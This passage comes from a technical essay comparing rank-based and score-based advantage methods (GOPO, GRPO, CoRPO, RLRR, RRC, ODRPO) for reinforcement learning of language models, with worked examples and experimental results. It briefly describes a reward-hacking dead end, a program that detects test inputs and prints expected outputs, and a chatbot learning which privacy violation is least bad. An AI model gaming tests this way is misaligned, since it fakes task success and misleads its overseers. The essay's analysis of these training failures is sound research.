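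Finally, rivals may gain by harming each other. Barlevy and Neal warn that contests between teachers in the same school could undermine useful cooperation, and suggest that whole schools could compete instead. This is less of a worry for sampled responses. A response benefits from lowering the ranks of others in its group, but if it is written independently, it can do that only by scoring higher. Sabotage becomes possible if several agents work in a shared environment, where one could delete another's files.

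Absolute standards also have problems. Glass describes a study in which eight judges set a pass mark for the same professional exam by two methods. One method required candidates to answer 69% of the questions correctly, and the other required 46%. Glass roughly estimates that 7% of candidates would pass under the first and 63% under the second. The difficulty of a question is also hard to predict. On one reading test, 88% of second-graders could pick out the word "girl" but only 56% could pick out "firm". Glass concludes that educators can judge "better" and "worse" but not "good" and "bad".

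That conclusion seems right for essays and conversation, where any pass mark would be partly arbitrary, but it is much less convincing for a program that must compile or a proof that a computer can check.

### The best failure and the worst success

Suppose a trainer scores responses out of 10, with 5 as the pass mark. On a hard prompt, five responses score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. On an easy prompt, they score 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. GOPO gives both groups advantages of +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, so training makes the failing response that scored 4 more likely and the passing response that scored 6 less likely.

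Mean-centring gives exactly the same advantages here, so it has the same fault, but ranking produces the fault in more groups. Suppose eight responses score 8, 2.9, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4, 2.2, 2.1 and 1, and only the first succeeds. The mean is 3, so mean-centring gives every failure a negative advantage. GOPO gives the three best failures +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29, because half the group always gets a positive advantage when there are no ties. With right-or-wrong scores and ties counted as one half, neither method rewards a failure or penalizes a success.

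Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, make this objection to GRPO. If $b$ is the group's average reward and $R_{\min}$ the lowest acceptable one, a failed response $y$ gets a positive advantage whenever

$$b<R(y)<R_{\min}$$

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to judge which of two programs was correct by rating each from 0 to 10. The reward depended on the difference between the two ratings, so one wrong verdict could score better than another. In an early batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each, 18% of all responses were failures with positive advantages.

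Their first remedy, the static bar, subtracts $R_{\min}$ instead of the group's average. Every failure then gets a negative advantage, but every response above the bar gets a positive one, including mediocre ones. Their second remedy, CoRPO, subtracts whichever is higher:

$$A(y)=R(y)-\max(R_{\min},\,b)$$

CoRPO works like the static bar while the group's average is below the pass mark, and like mean-centring once it is above.

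They tested the three methods on new pairs of programs like those in training, on pairs where both programs were right or both wrong, and on mathematics answers. The percentages they report correspond to these counts of correctly judged pairs:

| Test | GRPO | Static bar | CoRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One program correct, as in training | 170 of 196 | 166 | 166 |
| Both programs correct or both wrong | 68 of 98 | 77 | 74 |
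| One mathematics answer correct | 126 of 157 | 131 | 128 |

Both remedies did slightly worse on the training task and better on the others. The differences are small. A pair also counted as correct if any of 16 attempts judged it correctly, and with only two programs to choose between, that measures the variety of a model's answers at least as much as their accuracy. A single attempt with CoRPO was right only 37% of the time on pairs like those in training. Using four reward levels instead of ten raised this to 56%.

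There is also a theoretical reason to expect only small differences. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update, so the static bar and mean-centring have the same expected update, apart from the factor $(G-1)/G$ and any division by the standard deviation. CoRPO should be close to both. On average, the update depends on the difference between two responses' advantages, not on whether either one is positive, so a near miss still becomes more likely relative to a worse failure when both have negative advantages.

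The bar does change the noise. Suppose right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, the bar is 1, and the policy succeeds 5% of the time. In groups of eight, the mean square of the advantages is 0.95 with the bar and 0.04 with mean-centring. CoRPO also updates the policy when a whole group fails, which Garg and Venkatesh count as a benefit. Those groups do push down failures, but averaged over all groups, they add almost nothing to what the policy would learn with mean-centring. The differences between the methods may come from this noise, from step size, or from the trainer's discarding of groups with identical rewards. The extra noise isn't necessarily bad. In Garg and Venkatesh's later runs, CoRPO raised the probability of unlikely correct solutions about as much as that of likely ones, while GRPO favoured the likely ones.

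### When a near miss helps

Whether a policy should learn from its best failed attempt depends on what that attempt has in common with a successful one. Suppose a problem has two steps, and the policy gets the first right 10% of the time and the second, independently, 5% of the time. It solves the problem once in 200 attempts on average. If rewarding a correct first step raises that step's success rate to 90%, the policy solves the problem about once in 22 attempts, and the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a full solution rises from 4% to 31%.

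But a near miss can also be a dead end, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Suppose that 10% of responses are dead ends of this kind, nearly all the rest are worse failures, and correct responses are too rare to be sampled. If each kind has its own parameter, training on ranks raises the parameter of the dead ends by some amount $\tau$ and lowers that of the worse failures by the same amount. The probability of a correct response changes by the factor

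$$\frac{1}{0.1\,e^{\tau}+0.9\,e^{-\tau}}$$

This factor rises to 1.67 when half the responses are dead ends, because the worse failures have lost more probability than the dead ends have gained. It returns to 1 at 90% dead ends and falls to 0.33 at 99%. Mean-centring follows the same path at a different speed. A trainer who watched only the early steps could conclude that partial credit was helping.

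### A group in which every response breaks a rule

A safety limit is an absolute standard. Suppose a shop's chatbot must never reveal a customer's address, and someone asks it for one. All five sampled responses reveal at least part of the address. In the table below, the lowest acceptable score is 0. The last column shows the result of treating all rule-breaking responses as tied before ranking.

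| What the response reveals | Score | Mean-centred | GOPO | Static bar at 0 | Ties, then ranks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Town | −2 | +3.2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Street | −4 | +1.2 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Full address | −5 | +0.2 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Address and phone number | −6 | −0.8 | −1 | −6 | 0 |
| Address, phone and card numbers | −9 | −3.8 | −2 | −9 | 0 |

GOPO makes the chatbot more likely to reveal the town or the street. This could be progress if revealing less leads to refusing, but the chatbot could also settle into always giving the town. If it refuses only 1% of the time, 95% of groups of five responses contain no refusal, so most updates teach it which violation is least bad. When a group does contain a refusal, GOPO gives the refusal +2 and the least bad violation +1.

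Ranks also don't reflect how serious a violation is. Suppose a habit raises a response's score by 0.1 in 95% of cases and lowers it by 100 in the rest, and nothing else affects the scores. The habit lowers the average score by 4.9. But responses with it beat responses without it 95% of the time, so training on ranks strongly favours it.

The decision to refuse raises the same problem across prompts. Suppose that a model can't yet tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. Refusing scores 0.5 points lower than answering on the 90% that are harmless and 10 points higher on the other 10%, so refusing everything would score 0.55 points higher on average than answering everything. Training on ranks would still teach the model to answer everything, because answering scores higher on nine prompts out of ten. Once the model can tell the requests apart, it can learn the right behaviour for each from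 ranks alone, if its groups contain both refusals and answers.

### When paying by rank works

Economists have found conditions under which ranks provide exactly the right incentives. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, imagine two workers competing for a prize. Each worker's output is $\mu+\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is skill, which is costly to acquire, and $\varepsilon$ is luck. The winner earns $W_1$ and the loser $W_2$, however close the contest. When the workers are equally skilled, a little extra skill raises the chance of winning at the rate $g(0)$, where $g$ is the density of the difference between their luck. Each therefore acquires skill until its marginal cost is

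$$C'(\mu)=(W_1-W_2)\,g(0)$$

If a unit of output is worth $V$, setting the gap between the prizes to $V/g(0)$ leads workers to invest in skill until its marginal cost, $C'(\mu)$, equals $V$, which is the efficient level. Paying workers $V$ per unit of output has the same result, as does a suitable bonus for beating a fixed standard, provided that workers care only about their average pay.

A harsh supervisor who marks everyone down equally doesn't affect the ranks but can push good workers below a fixed standard. Without such shared errors, chance affects the result less under a fixed standard, because a worker's result depends only on errors in their own marks, while their rank also depends on errors in other workers' marks.

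Barlevy and Neal extend the result to teachers, who divide their effort among many students. Their scheme ranks each student at the end of the year against students who started at the same level in comparable classes, and pays each teacher a bonus proportional to the sum of the students' percentiles. The authorities don't need to know how much skill a mark represents. They can also set a new test every year without equating it to the last one, which gives teachers less reason to drill old questions. A trainer who uses ranks could similarly switch reward models during training without matching their scales.

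*Pay by Design* reports a randomized trial of the idea in 216 schools in western China. Teachers paid by percentile outperformed those paid by their class's average achievement or average gain, and students across the class benefited. The trial supports careful comparison between similar students, but it didn't test ranks against scores used with similar care.

Responses sampled from one policy meet several of the conditions unusually well. They answer the same prompt, so each contest is between equals. Lazear and Rosen show that contests between workers of unequal ability are generally inefficient. The samples are also independent, and any constant the reward model adds to the prompt's scores affects them all equally. Both results also require luck to play a large enough part, because otherwise workers may do better by giving up. This requirement matters less in training, which changes the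 policy in small steps instead of choosing the best strategy outright.

Equal luck across contests is the condition that fails most clearly. For a policy, luck is the random variation between samples. If this is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $g(0)=0.282/\sigma$, so the efficient prize is about $3.5\,\sigma V$. Barlevy and Neal say that if luck varies more for some students than others, the prizes must differ too. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 on one prompt and 2 on another, the second prompt's prize should be ten times the first's, but GOPO gives both the same prize. A trainer could multiply each prompt's rank advantages by the standard deviation of its scores, but this would require a common scale for scores across prompts, which using ranks was supposed to make unnecessary.

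Lazear and Rosen also assume that workers can't choose how much luck affects their output. A policy can choose this by taking or avoiding gambles, and ranks can then lead it to the worse option, as in the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a 40% chance of 10. Luck also doesn't include bias, such as a reward model's preference for long responses, and Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does nothing to prevent cheating.

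### Three ways to restore a standard

A trainer can combine ranks with an absolute standard in three ways. A *correctness gate* gives all failures the same lowest score before ranking, so quality affects the order only among acceptable responses. A fixed threshold, as in Garg and Venkatesh's two methods, prevents failures from getting positive advantages. The third option is an absolute reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, plus a small rank bonus to separate tied responses.

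The table applies these to three groups of five, again with a pass mark of 5. The scores are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 when none passes; 9, 4, 3, 2 and 0 when one passes; and 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 when all pass. The bonus in the last row is 0.1 times the group rank, and the trainer then subtracts the group's average reward.

| Method | Best failure, none passes | Best failure, one passes | Worst pass, all pass |
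|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain ranks (GOPO) | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Correctness gate, then ranks | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Static bar | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| CoRPO | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Pass or fail, plus a small rank bonus | +0.05 | −0.175 | −0.05 |

The gate is the only one of these methods that gives a near miss no advantage over a worse failure. It therefore suits rules with no acceptable degree of violation, and tasks where near misses often don't lead to a solution. However, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response fails, which happens in 66% of groups of eight at a 5% success rate. The gate also relies heavily on the checker, since a response that wrongly passes outranks every failure.

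A trainer could also use scores instead of ranks above the gate. Lazear and Rosen suggest a similar contract, with flat pay below a standard and pay that rises with output above it. They argue that combining a standard with pay per unit must be better than either alone, partly because it limits the effect of very bad outcomes.

Using a fixed bar changes what the policy learns less than you would expect from the signs of its scores, but it suits a trainer who wants partial credit and can tolerate more noise. It also requires a pass mark that means the same thing on every prompt.

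The small bonus gives the policy some guidance on hard prompts but lets success dominate whenever the group contains a successful response. Its size controls how strongly training pushes the policy toward near misses, so it can be larger when near misses share steps with a solution. The trainer should not divide by the group's standard deviation afterwards, because that would enlarge the bonus whenever every response fails, as it did in Wang's household-task experiments. Ranking the combined reward, as G3PO does, would enlarge it too.

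Until the chatbot that always reveals something produces a refusal, none of these methods can directly reward one. The trainer would have to supply an example, perhaps by first training the model on written refusals. A gate would then rank any refusal in a group above every violation.

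## Training experiments that compare ranks with scores

In 2026, several research groups compared training a language model on scores with training the same model on ranks, or on something close to ranks. The rank-based runs usually did better, by less than one percentage point in some tests and more than five in others. Most experiments also changed something else, such as the size of the updates or the source of the reward, so only part of the gain can be credited to ranking.

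### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, once with GRPO's z-scores and once with GOPO's ranks. Each step used 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarizing posts, chatting and following explicit instructions. The rewards came from public reward models with about 8 billion parameters.

For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared one response from each policy, shown in random order, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The response that was better on most of these criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rate over GRPO after equal numbers of training steps, averaged over three sampling temperatures, with the range of the individual results.

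| Model and task | First half of training | Second half | Final step | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, summaries | 57.5% | 56.9% | 56.0% | 52–61% |
| 8B, chat | 52.1% | 54.4% | 57.0% | 46–59% |
| 4B, summaries | 55.2% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 46–60% |
| 4B, chat | 51.3% | 54.4% | 53.7% | 47–60% |
| 1.7B, summaries | 55.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 51–62% |
| 1.7B, chat | 51.6% | 50.8% | 52.0% | 47–57% |

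GOPO won 55% of comparisons on summaries and 52% on chat. Of the 168 individual win rates, 22 were below 50%. The confidence intervals account for variation from repeatedly sampling responses from the trained policies, but not for variation between training runs. On IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can score, the 1.7B model's best GOPO checkpoint scored higher than its best GRPO checkpoint and came earlier in training.

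GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. On summaries, the 8B model did so at step 100 of 200, and the 1.7B model at step 250 of 500. When GPT-5 compared these earlier GOPO policies with the final GRPO policies, GOPO won between 50% and 53% of the time, so the two methods produced responses of about equal quality at equal reward. Most of GOPO's lead after the same number of steps seems to come from faster training, which larger updates could also achieve.

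### Larger updates at the same learning rate

For a group of $G$ responses without ties, the mean square of GOPO's advantages is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

compared with 1 for z-scores. For the groups of eight in these experiments, this is 12/7, the 1.71 mentioned earlier, so a typical advantage is 31% larger. If rewards are normally distributed, GOPO's average push towards higher scores is about 25% stronger and its noise about 31% stronger. Larger groups wouldn't remove the difference, because the mean square never falls below 4/3.

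The effect of larger advantages on training depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient steps, they make each step longer, and the KL divergence added per step grows with the square of the step's length. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. But even with Adam, larger advantages reduce the relative weight of the KL penalty, so making them 31% larger has about the same effect as weakening the penalty by 24%.

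Choi and colleagues attribute GOPO's faster learning partly to its larger updates. In their summarization runs, the KL divergence from the reference model rose more steeply with GOPO than with GRPO. They used a KL budget only to decide when to stop training the larger models. Training stopped once a model's GOPO policy had drifted as far from the reference model as the 1.7B model had in 500 steps. They compared GOPO with GRPO after equal numbers of steps, when GOPO had drifted further.

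Update size probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up. Updates that are 25% larger would reach a given reward in about 80% of the steps, not 50%. The relatively weaker KL penalty could explain some of the rest, because it lets the reward level off at a higher value. Ranking may also help directly, for instance by limiting the effect of outliers.

A fair control would multiply GOPO's advantages by $\sqrt{7/12}$, or 0.76, to bring their mean square down to 1. A second control would keep the z-scores and multiply them by 1.31, to show how much of the speed-up comes from larger advantages alone. The best learning rate may differ between methods, so it should be tuned separately for each, with equal effort. Comparing quality at equal KL divergence, over several training runs per method, would then show whether ranks produce better policies or only faster training.

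Some rank-based methods avoid the problem by passing ranks to GRPO as ordinary rewards. *RankBuffer* (2026) spaces its rank rewards evenly between −1 and 1, which GRPO then z-scores. In a group of eight, the best response gets +1.43, compared with +2 in GOPO.

### Ranking one reward model's scores

In *From Absolute to Relative* (ICML 2026), Niu, He and colleagues also gave ranks to GRPO as rewards. They call their method Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). The pure version uses each response's rank within its group as the reward. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the updates are about the same size as those from scores.

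Their writing experiment is the cleanest comparison of ranks and scores among these studies. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on a reward model's raw scores and then on the ranks of the same model's scores, and repeated this with a second reward model. A separate critic model graded the results on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks from six fields.

| Reward model | Trained on scores | Trained on ranks |
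|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork, 8B | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM, 8B | 73.12 | 74.71 |

For comparison, the model scored 70.90 after supervised fine-tuning. Ranks did better in all six fields with both reward models. The gains are small and the results include only one figure per method, so part of the gains could be due to chance. But they can't come from a different reward model or from GOPO's larger advantages.

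Changing the reward model made a much bigger difference. Niu and colleagues trained a *ranking reward model*, which reads several responses together and outputs their order instead of scoring each one separately. The policy trained on its rankings scored 81.33, which is 6.6 points higher than the best result from ranked scores. Both runs used ranks, so the improvement came from ordering the responses differently, and that order mattered more than the sizes of the scores.

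The benefit of ranks must come from the shape of their distribution, since one extreme score no longer squeezes the others together. Niu and colleagues instead credit the limited variance of ranks. A reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, while a reward model's scores have no such limit. But dividing by the standard deviation already fixes the overall size of the advantages, so this bound can't explain the benefit.

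### Adding ranks to right-or-wrong rewards

For mathematics and logic, where a program can check the answers, RLRR has a hybrid version. It keeps the correctness reward $s$, which is 1 or 0, and adds a small bonus that depends on the response's place $\rho$, from 1 for the best to $\rho_{\max}$ for the worst:

$$s+0.1\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\rho_{\max}}{\rho}-1\Big)$$

For a group of eight, the bonuses from best to worst are 0.100, 0.100, 0.093, 0.076, 0.054, 0.032, 0.014 and 0. The top two responses get almost the same bonus, and the largest gaps are in the middle of the group. Niu and colleagues nonetheless describe this bonus as a boost for the top responses.

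Both versions order the responses by correctness first. Among correct responses, shorter ones come first, with length compared in steps of 2,048 tokens, and the ranking reward model breaks the remaining ties. RLRR also clips the advantages, so that a correct response can't get less than −0.001 and a wrong one can't get more than +0.001. Pure ranking would penalize the worst correct response and reward the best wrong one, and clipping nearly removes both effects. In a group of eight wrong responses, though, the worst ones still get large negative advantages, so the policy still learns to prefer better wrong responses to worse ones.

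The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of logic puzzle, for two models that already had some training in reasoning. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Training | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, logic | 8B, mathematics | 8B, logic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.3% | 7.4% | 61.6% | 32.4% |
| GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
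| DAPO | 54.0% | 17.6% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| RLRR, pure ranks | 55.5% | 18.8% | 64.1% | 61.9% |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4% | 24.8% | 65.9% | 64.8% |

The hybrid did better than pure ranks in three of the four comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the other. Both versions put correct answers first, so they differ in how far apart they place right and wrong answers. Under pure ranks, the worst correct answer in a group of eight scores one step, or one seventh, above the best wrong one. In the hybrid, the gap is at least 1, and rank adds at most 0.1.

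RLRR's lead over GRPO is harder to interpret, because RLRR adds a reward model, a preference for short answers and the clipping. Niu and colleagues tested a version that still ranked correct answers above wrong ones but randomized the order within each class. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3% for GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the ranking reward model. The random-order version therefore achieved about 70% of the gain without any information about which correct answer was better. GRPO already rewards correctness, so the random order adds only noise. The random-order version's gain over GRPO may come from the clipping or from ordinary variation between runs.

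RLRR's lead over GRPO also varied with group size. It was 0.4 points with groups of four and 1.0 point with groups of eight, but the two tied at 55.4% with groups of sixteen. Niu and colleagues attribute this to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Only RLRR can learn from these groups, and they become rarer as group size increases. In one measurement with a right-or-wrong checker, only 48% of groups contained both right and wrong answers.

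In those unanimous groups, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small rank bonus to full size, just as it enlarged the prediction bonus in the household-task experiments. The effect on the final policy is hard to predict. Gao and colleagues tested this division with a bonus for diverse answers and found that dividing moved the probabilities at which training settled by up to 0.19. On their survey questions, dividing made little difference with two samples per question and slightly increased the error with four.

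Niu and colleagues also tried subtracting a fixed baseline instead of the group's average. Accuracy dropped significantly, and training became less stable for both GRPO and RLRR.

### Counting wins

A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads two responses, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. It doesn't naturally produce a score, so trainers often use the probability it assigns to its verdict as the score. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes the model's ability to compare, because it is almost always nearly certain after writing out its reasoning. When they trained a similar model to grade single responses, 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

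The baseline compares each response with a single opponent, the current policy's greedy response, and uses the probability of a win as the reward. Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) counts wins instead. One version compares the eight responses in a group with one another, which gives group ranks. The other compares each response with eight anchor responses from a fixed reference policy, which gives estimated reference ranks.

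The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to reason before answering. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench test general instructions, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score from an ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating one response | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
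| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

RRC raises the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 41.3% when it has the reward model judge every pair eight times and takes a majority vote. Without voting, its two versions reach 38.7% and 39.4%. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, but scores also rise on the other benchmarks.

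Extra judgements don't explain RRC's gain. In a test with a smaller reward model, Wang and colleagues gave the baseline as many judgements as RRC. The baseline reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% and 35.8% for the two versions of RRC. However, the baseline still used one opponent, while RRC used seven or eight. Beating five opponents out of eight is more informative than beating one, whether or not the trainer ranks the results. Wang and colleagues didn't rank the ordinary reward model's scores, which would have tested ranks against scores directly.

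In the experiment, reference ranks, based on wins against fixed anchors, gave higher results than group ranks in 16 of the 20 comparisons without voting, which covered two reward-model sizes, two ways of training the policy and five benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suggest that fixed anchors help because the standard doesn't shift as the policy improves. But the anchor version also uses more judging, since comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons per prompt, while comparing eight responses with each other takes only 28.

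### Whether counting wins preserves margins

Wang and colleagues claim that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another, because a much better response will beat many more opponents. They also prove that z-scored rewards give ideal advantages if the rewards are a linear function of true quality. The proof doesn't show that win counts are linear in true quality, and in their group version win counts usually aren't.

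Suppose four responses have true qualities of 10, 9.9, 1 and 0, measured in log-odds of preference. If a judge compares every pair and always picks the better response, the four responses win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. The gap between 10 and 9.9 then counts as much as the gap between 9.9 and 1.

A judge that sometimes errs would preserve more information about margins. If its chance of picking each response follows the Bradley–Terry model, the average number of wins is closer to the true spacing:

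| True quality | Average wins with a noisy judge | Reward after RRC's ordering, in wins |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.52 | 3 |
| 9.9 | 2.47 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0 |

RRC's group version discards this information. Its algorithm decides each pair by majority vote, then sorts the responses into a single order and rewards each one according to how many responses rank below it. The rewards are therefore always evenly spaced, as in GOPO. Sorting also resolves cycles in the judge's preferences, and the step that does this improved AlpacaEval 2 results by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

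The anchor version preserves some margins, because two responses of nearly equal quality often beat the same anchors and tie. But its gaps depend on where the anchors happen to lie, and it can't separate responses that beat all eight anchors. A response better than 95% of the reference policy's output beats all eight 66% of the time.

### A z-score for each threshold

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, proposed a method that falls between using scores and using ranks. They studied language models that rate responses from 1 to 10, and first measured how consistent one such rater was by having it rate eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts 16 times. Kendall's $W$, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, had a median of 0.614, so two rounds of rating the same eight responses had an average rank correlation of only about 0.59. With a rater like this, the order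 of the responses is also unreliable, and converting scores to ranks can't correct it.

Their method, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO), turns each rating into a series of yes-or-no questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? If a share $\mu_k$ of the group reaches threshold $k$, the advantage is

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{\mathbf{1}[r_i\ge k]-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}}$$

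Without the division, the terms would add up to the mean-centred rating. With it, each threshold gets its own z-score.

Suppose one response in a group of eight gets the top rating, three get a 5 and four get a 4. The table shows what happens when the top rating changes from 6 to 10.

| | Z-score | ODRPO | Ranks on GOPO's scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lead of a 5 over a 4, top rating 6 | 1.44 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
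| Lead of a 5 over a 4, top rating 10 | 0.53 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lead of the top response over a 5, top rating 6 | 1.44 | 3.02 | 1.14 |
| Lead of the top response over a 5, top rating 10 | 2.63 | 15.12 | 1.14 |

Like ranks, ODRPO keeps an outlier from shrinking the differences between the other responses, but it lets the outlier's own advantage grow with every extra point, which ranks do not. Patel and colleagues reduce this effect with weights that favour thresholds reached by about half the group. In their experiments, they also normalized the summed advantages across the whole batch, so a group with an outlier can still have more influence than other groups.

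The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B and averaged results over three benchmarks: factual accuracy, general instructions and IFEval. The best ODRPO variant improved on GRPO by 2.5% for the larger model and 1.5% for the smaller one. It improved on MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, by 3.3% for both. These are relative gains, and the largest is about 1.5 percentage points. On individual benchmarks, the variant won ten of twelve comparisons, tied one and lost one. Without any weights, ODRPO achieved three quarters of the gain over GRPO on the larger model, so most of that gain came from the thresholds or the batch normalization.

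ODRPO's gains may not come from handling noisy ratings, which was the motivation for the method. Patel and colleagues also had the rater judge each response up to 32 times and used the most common rating. This raised MaxRL's win rate on general instructions from 53.2% to 54.6% at best, while ODRPO reached 57.2% with one rating and 59.8% with 32. If ODRPO only protected training from rating errors, its lead should have shrunk as voting removed them, but it grew.

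In theory, ODRPO also has a fixed objective. In large groups it maximizes a sum of terms proportional to $\arcsin\sqrt{P_k}$, where $P_k$ is the chance of reaching threshold $k$. Patel and colleagues show that z-scoring the ratings directly has no fixed objective in a simple case with three rating levels and two responses, where z-scores are the same as ranks. But they acknowledge that the batch normalization they used breaks ODRPO's guarantee of a fixed objective, as does the weighting in their best variant.

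### Negative and null results

Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with GOPO to judge whether clinical trials had flaws that could bias their results. GRPO averaged 57.7% accuracy and GOPO 54.7%. On general medical questions, GOPO's outputs were unusable. However, GRPO was rewarded for correct answers, while GOPO was rewarded using a reward model's scores for its reasoning. Because the rewards differed, the result shows how much rewarding correctness matters on these tasks but doesn't show whether ranks are worse than z-scores.

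The paper's own method, G3PO, uses both rewards. It averaged 59.5% on clinical trials and 65.2% on medical questions, compared with 62.7% for GRPO on medical questions. The paper also reports that G3PO beat tuned weighted sums of the same two rewards. The comparison with weighted sums is fairer, but without ties, the mean square of G3PO's advantages is about twice that of GRPO's in a group of eight, so update size could again explain part of the gain.

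*HumorGen* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on highly rated jokes, then trained it further on the z-scored ratings of 24 jokes per prompt. Neither this extra training nor a standard method based on pairs of jokes made the model funnier. The jokes came from a fixed collection instead of the current policy, so the result may not carry over to GRPO or GOPO. But it suggests that on some tasks the choice of training data matters more than how the trainer converts ratings into advantages.

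### What each comparison isolates

None of the policies in these comparisons had more than 8 billion parameters. The table shows what each experiment changed and what it kept the same. The last two columns show whether differences in update size or reward source could explain the result.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Update size matched? | Reward source matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
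| GOPO against GRPO | Z-scores became ranks | Policy, prompts, learning rate, steps; GPT-5 as judge | No: mean square of 1.71 against 1 | Yes |
| RLRR, writing, ranked scores | Scores became ranks | Policy, critic model | Yes, with GRPO's usual division | Yes |
| RLRR, writing, ranking model | Separate scoring became joint ranking | Policy, critic model | Yes, with GRPO's usual division | No |
| RLRR, mathematics and logic | Added ranks, a length preference and clipping | Policy, answer checker | Partly: clipping changes it | No: GRPO used correctness alone |
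| RRC | Probability of beating one opponent became wins against several | Policy, reward model, GPT-5 as judge | Mostly: GRPO z-scores both | Partly: same model, different opponents |
| ODRPO | One z-score became one per threshold | Policy, rater, evaluation judges | Partly: normalized across the batch | Yes |
| GOPO against GRPO, clinical trials | Z-scores became ranks, and the reward changed | Policy, test questions | No | No |
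| G3PO against weighted sums | A weighted sum became a correctness-first ranking | Policy, both rewards | No | Yes |
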